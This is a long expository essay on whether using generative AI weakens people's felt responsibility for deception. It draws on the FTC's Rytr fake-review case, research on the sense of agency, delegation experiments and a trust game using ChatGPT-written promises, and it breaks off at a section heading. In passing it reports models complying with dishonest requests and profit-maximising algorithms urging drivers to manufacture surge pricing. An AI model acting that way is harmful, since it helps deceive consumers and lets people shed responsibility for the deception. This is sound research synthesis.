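# Generative AI and users' felt responsibility for deception

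## What felt responsibility is and how a generator might weaken it

Generative models produce text, images or video in response to a prompt, which is usually a short request in ordinary language. Because the user does not compose the result, researchers in psychology, economics and human-computer interaction have asked whether people feel less responsible for what a model produces on their behalf, and whether that makes them more willing to use it dishonestly. In everyday use, "responsibility" can mean several different things, and the question is hard to answer without separating them.

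Suppose a seller of dog shampoo wants better ratings. On Monday she poses as a customer and writes a glowing review herself. On Tuesday she asks a model for "a convincing five-star review", reads the result and posts it under a second invented name. Both reviews are fake and serve the same purpose, but she did not choose the words of the second.

The Tuesday case closely resembles a real one. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, brought a case against Rytr, a company selling an AI writing assistant with a setting for reviews. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, users could pick a tone, such as "convincing", and type in a few keywords. One user entered "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the tool returned a first-person testimonial from a dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. The user had mentioned none of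 these details.

### Being responsible and feeling responsible

The seller's two reviews have the same status under US law. Under the federal rule on consumer reviews, which the FTC attached to its *Warning Letter* (2025), a business may not "write, create, or sell" a review that materially misrepresents that the reviewer exists or has used the product. "Business" includes an individual who sells things, and the rule's wording does not distinguish between typing a review and generating one. A court can impose a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. However, FTC staff guidance exempts ordinary consumers from liability for what they write in reviews.

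The toolmaker's position has been more contentious. Rytr settled with the FTC and accepted a ban on offering review generation, but in December 2025 a commission with different members set the ban aside. In the *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners found that the alleged facts did not amount to a violation by Rytr and noted that the complaint never alleged that anyone had published the reviews. They added that those who use AI to break the law should be held accountable, so the reversal did not reduce the responsibility of Rytr's customers.

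*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the possibility that moral responsibility becomes hard to attribute among the developers of a model, the firms that deploy it and the people who use it. That is a fair worry about many uses of these systems, but it does little to excuse the seller. She intended to deceive, knew that the review did not come from a customer, and posted it. Even if a developer also deserves blame for making this easy, she is no less to blame.

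Felt responsibility is a person's own sense of being answerable for an outcome, as distinct from being legally or morally answerable for it. The seller could owe the same penalty for both reviews but feel responsible for only one of them. A driver can also feel responsible for an accident that nobody could have prevented.

Felt responsibility is easy to confuse with two related experiences. One is the sense of agency, which *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) defines in the standard way, as the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. It has no moral content of its own; people have it when they switch on a lamp. The other is psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own, regardless of who legally owns it. The seller might accept that posting Tuesday's review was her doing and still regard the prose as somebody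 else's, while taking some pride in Monday's.

### What counts as deception

Deception here means trying to make someone believe something one thinks is false. Philosophers usually also require the attempt to succeed. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false, so a lie that fools nobody does not qualify. Attempts are a better measure of people's willingness to deceive, since a seller whose fake review convinces no one was no less willing to post it.

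Unknowingly passing on a model's mistake is different from using a model to deceive. Suppose the seller asks a model to summarise a laboratory report on her shampoo, the summary gets an ingredient wrong, and she copies it into her listing in good faith. Buyers end up with a false belief that she never tried to give them. Some philosophers would call this mistaken deception, while many others hold that deceiving has to be intentional and use "mislead" as the word that also covers accidents. She may have been careless, and she may feel bad about it afterwards, but her case is not evidence about willingness to deceive.

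Generators probably make a case between these two more common. A model writes that the shampoo "stopped the itching within a week", and the seller posts the line with no idea whether it is true. The philosopher Thomas Carson's definition of deception, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, covers this conduct, because it requires only that the deceiver intentionally cause a false belief without believing it to be true. This matters little for a fake review, since the seller knows that the customer does not exist, and the review would deceive even if every statement about the shampoo were accurate. It matters more for a generated news item or product description, where "I didn't know it was wrong" may be true and also a convenient excuse.

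### How researchers measure the sense of agency

Psychologists distinguish two parts of the sense of agency. The feeling of agency is immediate and unreflective. People don't stop to think "I did that" when they press a light switch, but most would notice something odd if the light came on before they touched it. The judgement of agency is a person's considered answer when asked whether they caused an outcome. According to *The experience of agency* (2013), the judgement can build on the feeling but also draws on context, background beliefs and social norms. The seller could therefore conclude, correctly, that the review exists because of her, without having felt in control of it as it appeared.

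Researchers measure the judgement of agency by asking people about it. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), people instructed a computer that then moved a character in a simple game. After every 18 rounds, they rated how far they had caused the movement, from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement"). In *Who did it?* (Didion, Wolski and colleagues, 2024), an experiment on AI-generated pictures, participants reported how strongly they felt they had created each image. That wording is close to psychological ownership, though the researchers treat it as a judgement of agency. Ratings like these are weaker evidence when the outcome is shameful, because people have a motive to distort their answers.

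The feeling of agency needs an indirect measure, and the most common is temporal binding, also called intentional binding. People tend to perceive a voluntary action and its result as closer together in time than they were. Some experiments have participants watch a fast-moving clock hand and report where it was when each event occurred. Others ask participants to estimate the gap in milliseconds, which leaves them free to look at whatever is on the screen.

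A worked example shows how the estimates become a score. A participant presses a key and a tone follows 400 milliseconds later. She estimates the gap at 340 milliseconds. Subtracting the real gap from the estimate gives

340 − 400 = −60 milliseconds.

The negative sign means that she judged the gap shorter than it was. Researchers interpret this as binding, and therefore as a sign that she felt agency over the tone. Didion and colleagues used the opposite convention in the image experiment. They subtracted the estimate from the real gap, so the same answer would score +60 and a positive number would indicate binding.

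One trial of this kind is weak evidence, because people are poor at judging fractions of a second and some underestimate every interval, whether or not they caused anything. Researchers therefore average over many trials and compare conditions. In the image experiment, a circle filled in by itself in some rounds and after a click in others. If our participant also underestimated by 60 milliseconds when she was only watching, her −60 after a key press would not be evidence of a sense of agency. If she underestimated by 10 while watching, the remaining 50 could reflect a sense of agency.

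Kong notes that binding may also arise from causality and predictability, so a shortened gap need not reflect a sense of control. Measuring binding also requires a single discrete action and a single discrete result within about a second. Researchers in the image experiment had to prepare every possible picture in advance to control the delay, because the generator could not produce them on cue. Composing a prompt, waiting and reading three paragraphs is a very different kind of event, so laboratory binding scores apply to it only by analogy.

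### What makes a generator opaque

An opaque generator is a model whose user sees the request and the output but not how the model got from one to the other. The seller, for example, can't find out why the model gave her imaginary customer a spaniel, whereas anyone can open a spreadsheet cell and read the formula that produced a total.

She also can't predict the result in any detail. The same prompt can produce different reviews each time, and Didion and colleagues argue that this is partly the point of such systems, because people value novel and unexpected output and have to give up detailed control to get it. A text prompt gives the user only coarse control over an image generator.

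The output also contains things the user never asked for. In the image experiment, a participant who moved a lion's nose might find that the lion had become a fox. Text generators add facts in the same way. In another session from the Rytr complaint, a user entered "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection". The reviewer in the resulting text was a roofer by trade who had employed the company for more than two years, though the user had mentioned neither the profession nor the two years. Anyone who published that text would be telling a more elaborate lie than they had requested.

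Two theories of the sense of agency suggest that this would weaken it. On the influential comparator model, the brain predicts the result of an action and compares the prediction with what happens. People feel that they caused the result when it matches the prediction, so a user who cannot predict the output in detail should feel less agency. On a rival account, from the psychologist Daniel Wegner, people infer that they caused an event when they thought of it beforehand, the event fits the thought, and there is no other obvious cause. The seller wanted a five-star review before the model wrote one, and the review broadly fits that wish, but the model is another obvious cause. Kong goes further and argues that generative AI intervenes before any action, while a person is still forming an intention. If so, the seller might feel that she posted the review but not quite feel that she decided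 what it would claim. Kong offers this as a theory to test and reports no new data.

All of this concerns how the text was produced. The seller can still read every word before she posts it, and posting is an ordinary action that she controls. A person's sense of agency over a generated review may therefore depend a good deal on whether they are thinking of generating the text or posting it.

### The hypothesis as a chain

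The worry about generators and dishonesty is best understood as four claims: prompting a generator lowers the sense of agency, a lower sense of agency lowers felt responsibility, lower felt responsibility makes people more willing to deceive, and the right interface can reverse the effect. Each claim could be false even if the others are true, so each needs its own evidence.

There is some indirect evidence that prompting lowers the sense of agency. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026), in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, cite earlier studies in which people who perceived an AI system as more of an agent felt less agency themselves, even when their actual control had not changed. But people's feeling of agency does not always match their judgement of it. In the game experiment, Didion and colleagues found that players who gave a specific instruction judged that they had caused the outcome, although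 their time estimates showed no binding to it. Whether a study finds that prompting lowers agency may therefore depend on which of the two it measures.

People generally blame those who were in control, which suggests a link between agency and responsibility. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (2016) describes guiding such attributions as one of the main social functions of the sense of agency. But people can also accept responsibility for things they did not feel they controlled, as managers and parents regularly do. One participant in *Generative Confidants* (2026), an interview study of people who turn to AI for emotional support, reasoned that the user is "more responsible for the mistake" because nobody forced them to use the system. That argument depends on the choice to use the tool, so it would apply even if the user had no control over the output. However, the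 study's setting did not involve deception, and it is easier to accept responsibility for a hypothetical mistake than for a lie one has told.

Feeling less responsible is usually thought to make people more willing to deceive because it eases the discomfort of seeing themselves, or being seen, as dishonest. Anything that lets people shift responsibility elsewhere (moral disengagement, in the psychologist Albert Bandura's term) or leaves the facts conveniently vague (moral wiggle room, to economists) should therefore make deceiving easier. But generators also make deception cheaper. The FTC alleged that 24 Rytr subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, and that one had generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Unlimited output cost $29 a month. One would expect figures like these equally if the tool had eased its users' consciences or if they had no qualms to begin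 with and had simply stopped paying for labour. To tell these explanations apart, a study has to measure felt responsibility as well as dishonesty.

Didion and colleagues suggest adding "friction" to interfaces, meaning steps that slow people down and prompt them to consider their own responsibility before a computer carries out an instruction. They base this on their findings about feeling and judgement and did not test such a design. It could fail even if the rest of the chain is sound, for instance if users learn to click through the extra step without reading it. It could also prevent deception without strengthening felt responsibility. For example, a notice reminding the seller that fake reviews carry a $53,088 penalty might well stop her from posting one only because she fears the fine.

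## The case that delegation weakens responsibility

People have always had others do things they would rather not do themselves, and psychologists and economists have studied why delegating makes such things easier. Those who worry about AI and dishonesty think generators offer the same relief from responsibility to anyone who can type a request. Most of their evidence comes from experiments in which one person delegates to another, so their argument depends heavily on how closely a machine resembles a human agent.

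### Excuses and convenient ambiguity

Bandura's theory of moral disengagement tries to explain how people with ordinary moral standards break them without condemning themselves. On this account, people behave well partly because they expect to feel bad if they don't, but they can switch off that self-censure in particular cases. They may describe their actions in harmless terms, play down the damage or decide that the victim deserved it. They may also displace responsibility, by attributing their conduct to someone else (typically a superior who gave an order), or diffuse it, by treating their part in a joint effort as too small to count.

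The shampoo seller could use either excuse, telling herself that the model made up the part about the itching, or that the developer and the marketplace were as involved as she was. Her position differs from the usual case of displacement because she gives the orders. But Bandura also described superiors who want something improper done, so they keep their instructions vague and avoid asking questions. A three-word prompt and a quick glance at the result would serve the same purpose.

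Moral wiggle room is a related idea from economics. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Kuang, Dana and Weber asked whether people who share money in experiments care about the other person. They gave participants ways to blur the link between their choices and the results, and found significantly less generosity. *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes one version. A player deciding alone could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5, and most chose the even split. When two players decided together, the stranger lost out only if both chose selfishly, and each became much more likely to do so. Either player could still have guaranteed the fair result alone, but nobody could blame the harm on just one of them.

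In another version, players did not know how their choice would affect the other person but could find out at no cost by clicking a button. Many chose not to, and fair behaviour declined. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed this result in a double-blind experiment, which makes it less likely that participants were only trying to look good to the experimenter. The seller can similarly choose not to check a claim that a model makes about her shampoo.

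### Selfishness and blame when people act through others

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) introduced agents, which the wiggle-room experiments lacked. In three laboratory experiments, principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing. Principals never had to request a selfish split, because they could hire an agent who was likely to make one. Hamman and colleagues attribute the result to diffusion of responsibility, in which the principal feels less responsible and the agent feels that they are only carrying out orders. Their explanation is plausible, but they inferred these feelings from how people divided the money.

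Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied how people affected by a decision assign blame for it. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. One player, the dictator, could split 20 points evenly, giving everyone 5, or unfairly, giving 9 each to the dictator and a second player and 1 each to two receivers. The dictator could also hand the choice to the second player, who could not refuse it. One receiver could then give up a point to take up to seven from the others. In a separate version, the dictator could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew would pick the unfair split 40% of the time.

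| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from the dictator | Average points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator chose it (main version) | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Dictator delegated and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Dictator chose it (die version) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Dictator delegated and the die chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person therefore cut the dictator's punishment by 69%. In other groups that played the game ten times, the way receivers punished did not change with practice, and dictators delegated more often in the later rounds.

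Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a formula for responsibility, based on how much each player's action raised the probability of the unfair result. Let α be the share of dictators who choose unfairly, δ the share who delegate, and β the share of second players who choose unfairly when asked. Before anyone moves, the probability of an unfair split is

p = α + δβ.

Delegating changes this probability to β, and an unfair choice by the second player then raises it to 1. If delegating raised the probability, the dictator's share of responsibility is

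(β − p) / (1 − p),

and the second player bears the rest. In the main version α was 0.167, δ was 0.556 and β was 0.40, so p was 0.389 and the dictator's share was 0.011 / 0.611, or about 2%. Receivers were harsher than that. Of the points they took from the two players after a delegated unfair choice, a quarter came from the dictator. They may have misjudged how others would play, or they may have thought that handing over the decision was blameworthy in itself. Even so, the formula predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions.

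The dictators' own behaviour gives less support to the idea that delegation eases the conscience. When receivers could punish, 56% of dictators delegated, compared with 17% when receivers could not. Without the threat of punishment, 66% chose the unfair split themselves. Most people in this experiment seem to have delegated to avoid retaliation, and to have been content to be selfish in person when there was none to fear. The comparison is imperfect because some second players chose fairly, so delegating cost dictators who wanted the money some of it on average.

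People judging others are also more lenient about indirect harm, at least at first. In *Dirty work, clean hands*, Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) tested whether people judge a harmful action less harshly when someone carries it out through another party. They compared separate evaluation, in which each participant judges one case, with joint evaluation, in which participants see the direct and indirect cases together. Participants judged indirect harm less harshly under conditions that favour intuition, but not when they could reflect. If people judge their own conduct the same way, the seller might feel better about her generated review only until she compares it with the one she wrote herself.

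### Lying through someone else

All of these experiments concern money, and lying might be different. *Avoiding lying* (Erat, 2013) comes closest to testing delegated deception. Senders who could profit by misleading a receiver could leave the message to an agent. *Do I care if others lie?* (Kandul and Kirchkamp, 2016) summarises the results. Roughly 30% of senders delegated. When the lie would cost the receiver more, senders delegated more but were no more truthful. Women were more likely than men to use an agent, especially when the lie did greater harm. Receivers never learned who had sent the message, so fear of their blame cannot explain the delegation, which makes Erat's experiment better evidence about conscience than the punishment game is.

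Still, senders might delegate because they hope the agent will be honest, or because they dislike making the decision. Kandul and Kirchkamp ran a follow-up with 204 participants that helps to separate these motives. Two senders knew which of five boxes held their own prize and which held the receiver's. Each picked a box to recommend to the receiver and chose whether to send their own recommendation or the other sender's. In some rounds both prizes were in the same box, so nobody had a reason to lie, and 98% of the recommendations were true. In others the prizes were in different boxes, and only 21% were true. Senders delegated 10% of the time when interests coincided and 31% when they conflicted. The 10% presumably reflects indifference or curiosity, so conflict could explain the remaining 20 or so percentage points.

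When interests conflicted, 47% of senders who had picked the true box delegated, compared with 27% of those who had picked a false one. This looks like people letting someone else lie so that they don't have to. But senders who picked the true box were a minority. Multiplying the percentages shows that about 10% of all decisions under conflict came from senders who picked the true box and delegated, while about 21% came from senders who picked a false box and delegated. The first group may also have been less honest than their choice suggests, because a delegator's own recommendation reached the receiver only if the other sender had delegated too, so they gave up little by choosing the true box.

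After each round, senders could share their winnings with a different receiver. When interests had conflicted, those who had delegated gave away 4.65 units more, out of winnings of 80, than those who had sent their own message. Kandul and Kirchkamp had expected delegators to share less because they would have less guilt to work off. They suggest that delegation attracts people who find lying especially uncomfortable, and that these people then use generosity to deal with the discomfort that remains. If they are right, delegation reduces the discomfort of lying without removing it, and we cannot learn how guilty delegation makes people feel by comparing those who chose it with those who did not.

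Gawn and Innes (2019), in *Lying through others*, used experiments to test one explanation of Erat's result, that delegation reduces the aversion to lying itself. They found that people were more willing to lie through a delegate than directly. This is the most direct support for the view that an intermediary makes deception easier, but willingness to lie is again a measure of behaviour, so felt responsibility has to be inferred from it.

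### From human agents to machines

Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan extended this reasoning to AI in a 2021 review, *Bad machines corrupt good morals*. According to *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), the review argues that AI may make unethical behaviour easier by giving users psychological distance and reducing their guilt, especially when it acts as their delegate. *The power to harm* (Gratch and Fast, 2022) reaches a similar view, starting from research on human intermediaries. That research suggests that people who act through others treat those affected less kindly, receive less blame and expect less retaliation. AI assistants give ordinary users such an intermediary, and may bypass some of the social checks that restrain people who deal with others in person.

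One such check is the human intermediary, who can refuse a dishonest request and who, even after agreeing, knows something unflattering about the person who asked. If the seller wanted her neighbour to pose as a customer, she would have to ask someone whose opinion she cares about. She can skip that conversation by using a model. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) adds that human agents bear a moral burden when they carry out an unethical request, whereas a machine does not and may comply unless it has adequate safeguards. Developers do train models to refuse some requests.

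Köbis and colleagues distinguish between delegation interfaces that require explicit rules and those that accept a goal. Someone who writes out every step of a fraud has stated the fraud, and probably finds it about as morally uncomfortable as committing it unaided. Someone who sets a goal can leave the machine to find a dishonest way of reaching it. Köbis and colleagues cite ride-sharing algorithms that were meant to maximise profit and urged drivers to relocate to create artificial surge pricing. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview, Rahwan compares telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form with telling them to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way. In the team's experiments, people who instructed machines to report die rolls cheated more when they set goals than when they specified rules.

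There is independent evidence that people prefer to deceive without stating a lie. *Deceptive Communication*, a working paper on conflicts of interest, reports that senders prefer evasion to a direct lie, and prefer telling part of the truth most of all. The differences are modest in Warwick Business School's figures for choices of this kind: 46% of senders chose a direct lie over the truth, while 51% feigned ignorance, 54% stayed silent and 56% told a selective truth when they had those options.

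A request for a fake review is also harder to keep vague than instructions for a tax return. A seller who asks for "a convincing five-star review" has already asked the model to invent a customer, and the model adds only the details. If she had typed "help this listing sell" and the model had written a testimonial, she could more easily tell herself that she never asked for one. The argument that delegation weakens responsibility should therefore apply better to open-ended requests than to requests for something plainly fake.

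Put together, the case runs as follows:

1. Dishonesty has a moral cost, and some people pass up profitable lies to avoid it. Experiments support this for people who act on their own behalf.
2. Acting through an agent lowers the moral cost. The delegation experiments described so far show this only for human agents, and mostly infer it from behaviour.
3. Leaving the dishonest part unstated lowers the cost further. The evidence on evasion and wiggle room comes from people dealing with other people, with no machine involved.
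4. A generator resembles a human agent closely enough to give the same relief. This is an analogy, which experiments between people cannot establish.
5. A generator may give more relief than a human agent, because it seldom objects, does not think less of its user and can supply a dishonest method that the user never mentioned. This premise is about machines, and it depends partly on how developers build them.
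6. People will therefore deceive more readily through a generator than they would unaided.

This argument can hold even if users still feel that they caused the output. A principal who hires a selfish agent, for example, still knows that they hired the agent. If the argument is right, generators could encourage deception even among people who say, when asked, that the text exists because of them.

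### Whether a machine can share the guilt

The weakest point is the analogy between delegating to a person and delegating to a generator. Someone who delegates to another person can tell themselves that the other person did it, and that person can be guilty. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) gives two reasons why people blame those who carry out a decision as well as those who make it: implementers think about how to achieve the goal and know what they are trying to accomplish, and they directly cause the outcome. A generator directly produces the text, but it is far from clear that it knows what it is doing in the sense that makes a person blameworthy. It also has nothing to gain, whereas the delegates in the experiments by Bartling and Fischbacher and by Kandul and Kirchkamp profited from the unfair split or the lie, which made them credible culprits.

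In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, dictators who delegated the choice to a die were punished 36% less than those who chose unfairly themselves, about half the reduction that a human delegate brought. Delegation apparently reduces punishment somewhat even when there is nobody else to blame, but the rest of the reduction seems to depend on someone else making the choice. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that receivers punished an intermediary more for picking between two unfair outcomes than when the dictator picked one directly, even though the intermediary had no way to be fair. An intermediary who could only set off a random draw did not receive the extra punishment. A generator falls somewhere between a delegate who chooses and a random draw, because it selects words and details as a person would, but its user may regard the selection as mere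 computation.

Bartling and Fischbacher's formula assigns more responsibility to the user. If a model is certain to produce the deception its user wants, β equals 1, and the user's share of responsibility becomes (1 − p) / (1 − p), which is all of it. A human delegate takes a share because they could have chosen otherwise. By this measure, a dishonest user who chooses a machine because it obeys cannot shift responsibility to it.

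Studies of how people blame machines give mixed results. According to Hüholt and Szech's review, people blame AI less than humans for the same moral violation, which suggests that little guilt shifts to the machine. But Feier and colleagues (2021) found that observers punished decision-makers less for a bad outcome when they had delegated the task to a machine rather than a person. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) found no significant difference in perceived responsibility between all-human teams and teams that included a machine. Dong and Bocian (2024) found that people who evaluated joint decisions by a human and an AI attributed more responsibility to the AI when the transgression was their own than when it was someone else's. This last result matters most for felt responsibility because it suggests that people can blame a machine when it suits them, whether or not they would accept that excuse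 from others.

Delegating may ease guilt even when the delegate takes none of the blame. Kandul and Kirchkamp cite a bribery experiment by Drugov and colleagues (2014), who concluded that intermediaries made corruption easier by replacing a direct link with an indirect one, without reducing anyone's responsibility for the outcome. Rahwan makes a similar point with the example of a shoplifter who sends a drone into the shop. Nobody thinks the drone is guilty, yet sending it may feel different from taking the item by hand. A human accomplice can add to the discomfort, because the principal has drawn someone else into wrongdoing. A machine cannot share the guilt as a person can, but using one removes that reason to feel guilty.

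The seller also has more control than the principals in the delegation experiments, who gave up the final decision. A dictator who delegated the choice could not inspect or veto the second player's split, and a sender who delegated could not read the message before it was sent. The seller can read her review and reject it before posting it. A closer match would be a seller who tells an AI agent to improve her ratings and lets it write and post anything without her approval.

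## The case that users still hold themselves responsible

Critics of the delegation argument, which compares prompting a generator to giving somebody else a dirty job, think the shampoo seller delegates very little of the deception, because the model's draft misleads nobody until she posts it. They also doubt that a rise in AI-assisted deception would reveal much about people's consciences, since inexpensive tools that follow instructions would increase it even if everyone's morals stayed the same.

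### Delegating a draft and delegating an act

When someone delegates an act, the agent does the part that affects other people. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, the machine reported the number that determined the payment, so participants who gave it a goal never had to state a false number themselves. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, 95% of people were truthful when they reported the roll themselves, while over 84% cheated when they only had to set a goal.

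Someone who asks an AI for a draft gets it back before it can affect anyone. If the seller then posts the review, she carries out the deception herself.

Observers seem to hold people responsible for that last step. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, asked 1,802 people in four countries to judge a fictional blogger called Robin. Robin either wrote a post by hand or typed short prompts into a language model, skimmed the result and published it. When the post was full of harmful disinformation, American and Chinese participants blamed Robin about equally in both versions. British participants blamed Robin 11 points more, on a 100-point scale, for using a standard model. When the post was useful, Robin received 12 to 25 points less credit for using the model, depending on the country. Using AI therefore reduced Robin's credit without reducing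 the blame. But Robin was careless rather than trying to deceive, and people may judge a stranger more strictly than themselves.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked participants to imagine approving bank loans in a two-member team with either an AI system or a human colleague. After learning that an audit had blamed the team for discriminatory lending, participants used a slider to divide responsibility between themselves and their teammate. Those with an AI teammate assigned themselves 48 points out of 100, compared with 41 for those with a human colleague. In a second scenario, about loans that customers could not afford, the figures were 59 and 48. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to a belief that an AI system has less autonomy than an employee, which leaves more of the responsibility with the human.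 When participants judged someone else's team, this belief accounted for a little under half of the effect.

These scenarios were imaginary, and nobody was clearly at fault for the mistake in them. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies. They also compared working with an AI teammate to working with a human one, whereas the seller would otherwise write the review alone. Participants with an AI teammate still assigned it about half the responsibility, so people could feel less responsible working with AI than working alone, even if they feel more responsible than they would with a human teammate.

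These results are compatible with Dong and Bocian's finding, in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, that people tend to blame machines for their own transgressions. A machine may be a less effective scapegoat than a colleague, but people may still blame it when they have something to explain. In one of Dong and Bocian's experiments, which used ratings of a self-driving car's agency as a stand-in for its responsibility, the difference was modest: participants rated the car 3.9 on a seven-point scale when they imagined owning it and 3.5 when it belonged to someone else.

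The chance to review a draft also matters only if people use it. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that sometimes suggested sentences with deliberate spelling or grammar errors. Participants could reject or correct every suggestion, but they accepted some of the faulty ones. Those who had watched an explanation of how the system worked left more errors in their letters than those who had learned only how to use it. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI tool for people offering mental health support online, several participants who had edited the tool's text described themselves as proofreaders, not authors. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), by contrast, most participants treated the AI's text as a first draft and saw themselves as refining it and giving it a personal voice.

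Performing the final act themselves does not keep people honest either. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) had participants roll a die in private and report the result for money after reading advice. Advice that encouraged dishonesty increased lying, although participants still made the false report themselves. The effect was the same whether a person or a language model had written the advice, and telling participants the source made no difference, so in this setting AI advice and human advice worked equally well as an excuse.

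### How deception could rise while morals stay the same

A little arithmetic shows why the amount of deception is a poor guide to conscience. Suppose that people deceive when the gain, g, is greater than the cost of producing the deception, c, plus its moral cost, m:

g > c + m.

A seller might expect a fake review to bring her $6 in extra profit (g), value the time needed to write it at $5 (c), and be willing to pay $3 to avoid feeling dishonest (m). She doesn't write it, because the total cost of $8 exceeds the profit. If a model cuts the cost of writing to 10 cents, the total falls to $3.10 and she posts the review, even though her moral cost is still $3. More convincing text would have a similar effect by raising g. Someone who counted only the fake reviews could not tell whether c had fallen, g had risen or m had fallen.

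*Experimental Evidence for Efficiency Gains on Trust via AI-Mediated Communication* describes two online studies with 1,637 participants in total, some of whom could write a message to win a partner's trust before a game played for money. Those with an AI assistant wrote faster, and their messages earned about as much trust as messages written without one, even when the partner knew about the assistant.

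Dishonesty may also increase because machines comply more often than people do. If 30 out of 100 sellers would ask someone to write a fake review, and half of the people they asked refused, there would be 15 fake reviews. If the same 30 sellers asked a model that never refuses, there would be 30, although no additional seller would have become willing to cheat. Some of the work by Köbis and colleagues fits this explanation. PsyPost's summary of that research, *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI*, reports that people who wrote instructions in ordinary language did not request significantly more cheating from machines than from human agents. Any extra dishonesty would then have to come from how the agents responded.

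Selection could also mislead researchers. If habitual cheats adopt generators first, users will appear less honest than non-users even if the generators did not cause the difference. Kandul and Kirchkamp suspected that delegation attracts people who find lying especially uncomfortable, which could bias the comparison the other way. Selection is probably not the whole explanation when a machine performs the act, because PsyPost reports very similar results whether participants had to delegate or chose to. For drafts, the best evidence comes from a trust game.

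### Promises written by ChatGPT

Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in times of AI*, paired 1,082 people online for a preregistered experiment. One member of each pair, the trustor, could stay out of the game, in which case both received £1.25. If the trustor went in, the other member, the trustee, chose whether to roll a die. A trustee who did not roll kept £3.50 and left the trustor with nothing. A trustee who rolled received £2.50, and the trustor won £3 on any number except 1. (The printed instructions give this prize as £2.50, but the paper's description of the game and one of the messages used in it both put it at £3.)

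Rolling cost the trustee £1 and gave the trustor 5/6 × £3 = £2.50 on average. Going in therefore paid the trustor more than £1.25 on average only if more than half of trustees rolled. A trustor who received nothing could not tell whether the trustee had refused to roll or had rolled a 1, so selfish trustees had an excuse.

The researchers randomly assigned pairs to three conditions. In the control condition, nobody could send a message. In the communication condition, trustees could write one to the trustor before the game. In the AI condition, they could write their own or pick one of five promises generated by ChatGPT. The researchers had chosen these promises after a separate test in which 99 people did no better than guessing at telling AI messages from human ones. Broken promises are a reasonable measure of deception here because trustees sent their message and decided whether to roll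 in the same session, so those who promised to roll and then didn't had probably never meant to.

| | Control | Communication | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustees who rolled | 46% | 66% | 76% |
| Trustors who went in | 42% | 56% | 51% |
| Trustees who promised to roll | n/a | 56% | 82% |
| Promises that trustees kept | n/a | 79% | 78% |
| Trustors who went in after a promise | n/a | 62% | 57% |

Trustees behaved somewhat better in the AI condition than in the ordinary communication condition, although the difference was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If using AI-written messages had eased their consciences, they should have behaved worse. They made many more promises and kept them just as often. Trustors who received a promise were a little more sceptical in the AI condition, estimating that 57% of trustees would roll, compared with 63% in the communication condition,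 a gap just short of significance. Because trustors could not tell who had written a promise, their scepticism also affected trustees who had written their own.

The loss of trust in the promise experiment, where a human still decided whether to roll, was small compared with what happens when a machine takes over the decision. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people became less fair, trusting and cooperative in two-player games when ChatGPT decided on their partner's behalf.

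In Bogliacino and colleagues' experiment, trustees kept 78.3% of the promises they took from ChatGPT and 78.9% of those they wrote themselves in the same condition. This contradicted the researchers' prediction that trustworthy people would write their own messages, while less trustworthy people would leave their promises to ChatGPT to avoid guilt. The result is evidence against the idea that people use a generator to distance themselves from a lie, and against the simplest version of the selection explanation, in which dishonest people are the ones who turn to AI.

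The comparison between ChatGPT promises and self-written ones is weaker evidence than the sample of 1,082 suggests. The reported percentages imply that 129 trustees used a ChatGPT promise and only 19 wrote their own, of whom 15 kept it. With so few people in one group, the true difference in promise-keeping rates could be as large as 20 percentage points in either direction. The comparison between randomly assigned conditions is much stronger because it covers everyone and does not depend on who chose which kind of message.

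The same figures also illustrate how deception can increase without people's morals changing. In the communication condition, 21 of 178 trustees (12%) promised to roll and didn't, compared with 32 of 181 (18%) in the AI condition. The increase could be due to chance, but it is what we would expect if promises became easier to make and people remained equally likely to keep each one.

Less reassuringly, only one trustee in the AI condition advised the trustor to stay out, whereas 15% of messages in the communication condition did so. Most of the trustees who sent those messages did not intend to roll, so they were giving an honest warning at some cost to themselves. A menu of attractive promises may have displaced these warnings, which people had come up with by themselves.

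### How far the promise experiment reaches

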